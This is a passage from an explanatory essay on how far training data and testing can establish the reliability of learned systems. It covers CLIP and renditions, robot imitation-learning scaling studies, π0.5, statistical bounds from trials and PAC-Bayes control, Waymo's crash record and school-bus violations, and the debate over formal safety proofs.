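| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

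The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, and slightly more accurate on natural images. This comparison is imperfect because the random sample also contains many collages and other ambiguous images that the natural set lacks. The mixed sets in the last two rows avoid this problem because they differ from the first set only in that renditions replace some of the natural images. Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

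Training on natural images helps a model recognise drawings. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is well above guessing, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But most of the apparent extrapolation to a new style came from having similar images in the training data. A new sketch falls within the training distribution of a model trained on millions of sketches, even if the test was designed to go beyond the training range of ImageNet models.

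If a model needs to recognise drawings, adding drawings to its training data works. But CLIP's success on drawings doesn't show that it will handle styles that are rare on the web, such as thermal images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only one division between styles, and their largest training sets were a seventh the size of CLIP's. They expect the result to hold for larger sets, because the proportional loss on renditions was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images. They also expect it to hold for other styles, which they have not tested.

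### More places or more demonstrations

To collect robot data, somebody has to go to each place and record the task, whereas pictures accumulate on the web. It therefore matters whether to spend the next day of work recording in a new place or making more recordings in an old one. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm.

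People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, so they did not need to transport a robot. In one task, the arm had to pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and set it down on a coaster, with the cap left on during the tests. In the other, it had to place a computer mouse on a mouse pad. The researchers recorded each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and trained policies on data from between 1 and 32 of these places. They tested every policy five times in each of eight new places, with new objects. The testers scored each step and ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which.

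The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. The "all" columns use every valid demonstration, about 110 per place. The other columns use about 450 demonstrations in total, regardless of the number of places.

| Training places | Bottle, all | Bottle, 450 | Mouse, all | Mouse, 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
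| 32 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Spreading 450 demonstrations of the mouse task over 32 places instead of 4 raised the score from 0.39 to 0.85. Using all the demonstrations from those 32 places, about eight times as many, raised it only to 0.92. In another experiment, which used 16 places, increasing the demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 slightly lowered the score on both tasks. Lin and colleagues recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

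They also fitted a power law to the shortfall, which is 1 minus the score:

shortfall = β × (number of places)^α, with α negative.

Under such a law, doubling the number of places removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall each time, so each equal gain in score requires more additional places than the last. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 places, 37 times as many as the researchers had. The fit uses six data points and assumes that the shortfall will keep shrinking towards zero. Lin and colleagues left the prediction for others to check.

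The researchers followed their own recommendation on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for both in one afternoon. The next table gives success rates in eight new places for policies trained in 32 others.

| Task | Average | Worst place |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 85% | 40% |
| Mouse | 92.5% | 80% |
| Towel | 87.5% | 60% |
| Charger | 90% | 60% |

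The averages are impressive for so little work. The worst results are harder to interpret, because 40 per cent means two successes in five attempts. Five attempts are too few to tell a difficult kitchen from bad luck. Even if the true success rate for the bottle task were 85 per cent everywhere, there would be about a one in five chance of a result that bad in at least one of the eight places.

The 32 places were enough only because the policy's image-processing network had already learned from a large, much broader collection of pictures before it saw any demonstrations. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on half of the bottle demonstrations, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

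### A hundred homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, relied even more heavily on data from elsewhere. Its model controls a two-armed wheeled robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes out the next small step, such as picking up a pillow, and then produces the movements for it.

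The team recorded about 400 hours of this type of robot working in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources such as other robots (including arms mounted in a wider range of homes), laboratory tasks and captioned web images.

To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version trained on the same number of distinct samples, so the amount of data did not grow with the number of locations. They tested the versions in mock rooms absent from the training data, on four tasks such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations.

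They also trained a comparison model on data from the test rooms themselves, and the model trained on 104 other locations did about as well. By this measure, the generalisation gap between familiar and unfamiliar rooms had almost disappeared. They trained two further models on only the mobile robot's own data, one from the 104 locations and one from the test rooms, and both did much worse. Training on data from the test rooms therefore did not make up for the missing data from other robots and the web.

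Leaving the other robots' data out of training significantly reduced performance on the household tasks. Leaving out web images made no significant difference on those tasks, but it reduced performance when the robot had to pick up kinds of object that were missing from its own recordings. Black and colleagues suggest that the web images had supplied knowledge of those objects. If so, an object missing from the robot's recordings may still be covered by the model's wider training data, much as sketches were by CLIP's.

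The team tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials for each task. They report consistent success and say that the mock rooms gave a fair picture of performance in real homes. The score is roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink earns about 50 per cent. A robot can therefore have a high average score without usually finishing the job.

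Three homes are also a small sample, and the tasks were similar to those in training. Physical Intelligence describes the model as "far from perfect". The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. Its arm sometimes hid the spill the robot was meant to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

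### New tasks as well as new places

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, which it trained further with reinforcement learning to make the robot faster and more reliable. In April 2026 it presented π0.7, which is meant to handle new tasks by recombining skills from its training. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the researchers call this early signs of "compositional generalization".

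The best-known example is a robot that cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer. The website Live in the Future reports that the training data contained only two episodes with an air fryer, one in which a robot pushed it closed and one in which a robot put a plastic bottle inside. Counting such episodes is the right kind of check because it tests whether an apparently new skill was already in the data. But π0.7 is built on Gemma 3, a Google language model that was probably trained on many descriptions of how air fryers work. The movements may have been a new combination even if the procedure was familiar. We also can't tell from one successful demonstration how often the robot would fail.

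In a larger comparison, *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies, including π0.5, on a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk and handle objects. Ten of the twelve had already trained on broad data. The researchers then trained each policy on 50 household tasks demonstrated by people and tested it on those tasks, on new tasks in the same rooms, and on new tasks in new rooms. Success rates dropped sharply in both tests with new tasks. The policies' ranking stayed largely the same, so results on familiar tasks were a reasonable guide to which policy was better, though they did not reliably predict its success rate on new tasks.

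This is consistent with the results from real homes. The π0.5 robot did familiar kinds of task in new homes after training in about 100 other homes, whereas the humanoid faced new tasks, and *LocoManiLab* has only 13 rooms. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task and did not test new tasks either. They thought generalising across tasks would require data from thousands of tasks. A claim that a robot works "in any home" can therefore be well supported for a familiar task, such as putting dishes in a sink, but almost untested for other tasks.

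### Agents with undisclosed training data

Developers can use reinforcement learning to apply the same approach to language models that act as agents, for example by writing software or using websites. Each environment is a task with an automatic check, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests, and the training distribution is the mixture of tasks. Developers could leave out a family of tasks, such as everything that involves spreadsheets, just as they would leave out one kind of noise, and see whether training on the other tasks improves performance on spreadsheet tasks.

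Leaving a family out completely is difficult because a language model has almost certainly read instructions for spreadsheets before its training as an agent begins. The remaining tasks may also overlap with the missing family. An agent that practises comparing prices on shopping websites learns some of what it needs to compare rows in a table. If its success rate on spreadsheets rises from 30 to 50 per cent after training, the improvement could come from a general skill, such as checking its own work, or from spreadsheet-like tasks that the developers had assigned to another family. A general skill would be more likely to help with the next unfamiliar family.

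The most informative test would follow the method that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used for drawings. Researchers would train two agents from the same model, one with the spreadsheet tasks and one without, then compare them on new spreadsheets. Only someone who controls the training data can run this test. Developers of the leading commercial models usually don't disclose their mixture of training tasks, so outsiders can test an agent on tasks they write themselves but can't determine how new those tasks are to it.

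CLIP posed a similar obstacle, because OpenAI had not released the 400 million images it was trained on. Researchers got round this by training their own versions on public collections. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took several days to train each model on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors. Few groups outside the large developers could afford to train their own version of a leading agent.

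## What repeated trials and field records can establish

Outsiders who cannot inspect an agent's training data can still run the agent many times and count its failures. This method works for a walking robot or a driverless car, and it requires no theory of how training produced the policy. They can use the count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those in the trials.

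### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean record rules out every failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate it leaves open satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

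The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A system with no recorded failures can still fail every time under a chosen disturbance. The four-legged robot, for example, survived 1,000 trials under standard pushes but always fell to a learned adversary. The bound limits only how often random pushes happen to form a fatal sequence, not how often the robot falls when an adversary chooses the sequence. In the earlier example with seven pushes, a tester would need more than 6 million random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fall at least once.

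Trials are often less independent than they look. The bicycle robot of Jenelten and colleagues made its 79 outdoor runs on only four days, and conditions were similar for runs on the same day. For questions about the season or the weather, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 79. Similarly, 1,000 trials with one robot in one laboratory provide little evidence of how results would differ with other robots or in other laboratories.

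A clean record is also weaker evidence if a team tested several policies and chose one for its record. If 20 policies each fail in 0.3 per cent of trials, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them completes 1,000 trials without failing. The team would have to test its chosen policy on fresh trials before applying the bound.

### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, American traffic killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no worse:

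n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the reported human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

The 275 million miles must be free of deaths. The formula Kalra and Paddock give for tests in which failures occur leads to the following distances.

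| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent takes even more driving, because researchers need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100. If the cars are 20 per cent safer, showing that they are safer at all takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the cars about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance.

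*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for calculations with 44 or 96 expected deaths, because the normal distribution is a good approximation for counts of that size.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that, before releasing driverless cars, developers cannot establish their safety by test driving alone. They call for other ways to demonstrate safety and for regulations that can adapt as evidence arrives.

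### A bound from the training environments

The 3/n bound requires fresh trials, since a policy may have memorised its training environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, obtained a guarantee from the training environments themselves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies before looking at any environments. For a neural network, this could be a random scatter of weights around some starting values.
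2. Draw N training environments independently from the distribution the robot will face in use. The engineers don't have to be able to describe this distribution, but they need a sample from it.
3. Use the results in these environments to choose a new distribution P over policies. The robot's policy is a random draw from P.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the average cost in new environments. Cost runs from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe run.

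With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of training environments, the average cost in new environments is at most

average training cost + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies from its starting point. Memorising particular environments lowers the training cost but usually requires a large move, which raises the limit. Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the whole expression.

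Suppose policies drawn from P collide in 5 per cent of 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.05. The square root is then 0.093, which gives a limit of about 14 per cent. With 10,000 environments and the same divergence, the limit falls to 8 per cent. A finished policy that collides in 5 per cent of 1,000 fresh environments has a limit of about 6 per cent. The PAC-Bayes limit is looser, but it requires no separate test environments.

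Majumdar and colleagues report these guarantees, calculated with a slightly tighter version of the formula.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed average success |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 87.9% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% |

They also flew the real drone, a Parrot Swing, through obstacle layouts it had not trained on, in a netted area, with simulated depth readings. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it, because a drone with a true success rate of 72 per cent would do at least as well about one time in 20. The drone trained in simulation, so the theorem covers real flights only if the simulator reproduces them well enough.

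Unlike the earlier bounds for an ideal learner, the PAC-Bayes bound applies to whatever distribution over policies training produces. But it limits only an average, so a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent is compatible with the drone crashing every time in up to 11.4 per cent of environments. A guarantee over a whole set of environments, such as all rooms where the gaps between obstacles exceed a stated width, would have to hold for every layout in the set.

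Majumdar and colleagues mention two ways engineers have obtained such guarantees. One is to give the robot an emergency manoeuvre that always works, such as stopping, but this can make the robot extremely cautious. The other is to assume that obstacles are far apart, which is rarely true in real places.

The assumption in step 2 is a more serious problem, because the robot may end up in environments of a different kind. Majumdar and colleagues extend the theory to this case, provided the new distribution diverges from the old one by at most some number B. In the simplest form of their result, the upper limit on average cost is B plus the average of e^(cost − 1) over environments of the old kind. For a policy that collides in 5 per cent of those, the limit is 40 per cent even if B is zero. Engineers would also need to know B, which they cannot calculate without knowing a good deal about where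 the robot will work.

### The record of a driverless taxi service

A field record comes from the conditions in which people use a system, so nobody has to guess the distribution of those conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage and crashes for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those areas without a human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles.

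| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is too large to be luck. Even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce nine, that is still about 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had.

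Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still show about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day with the available mileage data, although crash rates are higher late at night.

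Waymo's total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this does not settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone with the human rate, and it counts them together with serious-injury crashes.

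The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure.

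Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

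### What the critics say

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections to Waymo's figures. One is that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking rather than that of the driving software.

Waymo cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with it. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than those in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference. But drivers of new cars can still be drunk or distracted, and Waymo's page has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

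According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of overall results can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. School buses are an example of an unusual situation. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children cross. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

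Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. In 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A violation of this kind does not appear in the crash rates in the table if nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys. A system can therefore have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one recognisable situation, like policy A, which falls on one floor in 100. The injury record still matters more to someone deciding whether the cars reduce harm overall, but the violations are more informative for a parent whose child takes the bus.

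A field record also becomes outdated as the software changes. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software because the totals for a single version would be too small to support strong conclusions. The five areas get no significant snowfall, so the record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow.

### Why the record cannot credit a training method

Waymo's safety page has less detail about its simulations than about its crashes. Waymo counts simulated driving as part of its software's experience. The page also describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The page does not explain which conditions Waymo's simulator varies during training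 or how widely, so readers cannot tell from the crash record what domain randomisation contributed.

Even full disclosure would not settle this, because the record reflects the whole system. The cars carry expensive sensors, keep to speed limits and can get advice from a human in unusual situations. They operate only where and when the company allows. Any of these could explain part of the difference from human drivers.

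To isolate the effect of training, the company would have to run two fleets that differ only in how their policies were trained, as Jin and colleagues did with a robot at a table. Suppose one version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has 20 per cent more. Each fleet would need to drive more than 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's entire record, for even odds of detecting that difference at 95 per cent confidence. The company would also be exposing the public to a version it suspected was worse.

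### Whether to require a proof

Since neither trials nor mileage can rule out a rare failure, some researchers want developers of high-stakes systems to provide proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a programme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. They acknowledge that the proof holds only relative to the model.

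Critics reply that this condition is the hard part, because a correct proof about an incorrect model does not protect anyone. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post for his graduate course on control, does not discuss the proposal but gives reasons to take the objection seriously. He writes that "no one knows" how accurate a simulator needs to be. One of his students presented work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. Yet two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller acts on them. He writes that a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", which engineers usually cannot know beforehand.

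Recordings may not reveal the errors either. An expensive robot always runs with its basic controllers on, to protect the robot and the people nearby, so engineers only observe their combined behaviour. Recht gives the general algebra. As a simple case, suppose a robot's lean grows by some factor at each step, and a controller subtracts half the lean multiplied by the strength of the motor.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
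|---|---|---|
| Growth of the lean without control | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Strength of the motor | 1 | 2 |
| Combined factor, correcting half the lean | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Combined factor, correcting 0.3 of the lean | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1 |

With the original controller, both models predict that each lean shrinks to 0.7 of its size, so engineers can't use recordings of that controller to determine which model is right. With a gentler controller, the robot stays up in model 1 but falls over in model 2. Someone who had adopted model 1 could give a valid proof that the gentler controller is stable, but the real robot would still fall if model 2 described it correctly.

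Supporters of proof have a good answer to this example, which is to prove stability for both models. The gentler controller then fails the check, and the original one passes. More generally, a proof can cover a set of models, and it requires engineers to write down their assumptions, some of which they can check by measurement before or during use. A robot with a proof for floors with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 could be programmed not to enter a building with slipperier floors. A good average result from randomised training does not come with stated limits like these.

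Using a set of models works only for errors that somebody has thought to include, and a set large enough to allow for anything brings back the caution of robust control. Domain randomisation also requires choosing what to vary. Recht asks what it would mean to sample the friction of a surface, and which distribution would be right.

In practice, he writes, engineers deploy a system, find out what went wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and try again. He describes this cycle with some sarcasm, and says it drives older control theorists mad. It can be reasonable when a failure means a broken rim in a laboratory. On public roads, failures can hurt other people, which is the strongest reason to ask for a proof wherever a model is good enough to support one. A model of an emergency brake on a dry, level road may be good enough, since the physics is simple and engineers can measure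 it. There is no comparably complete model of how pedestrians and other drivers behave.
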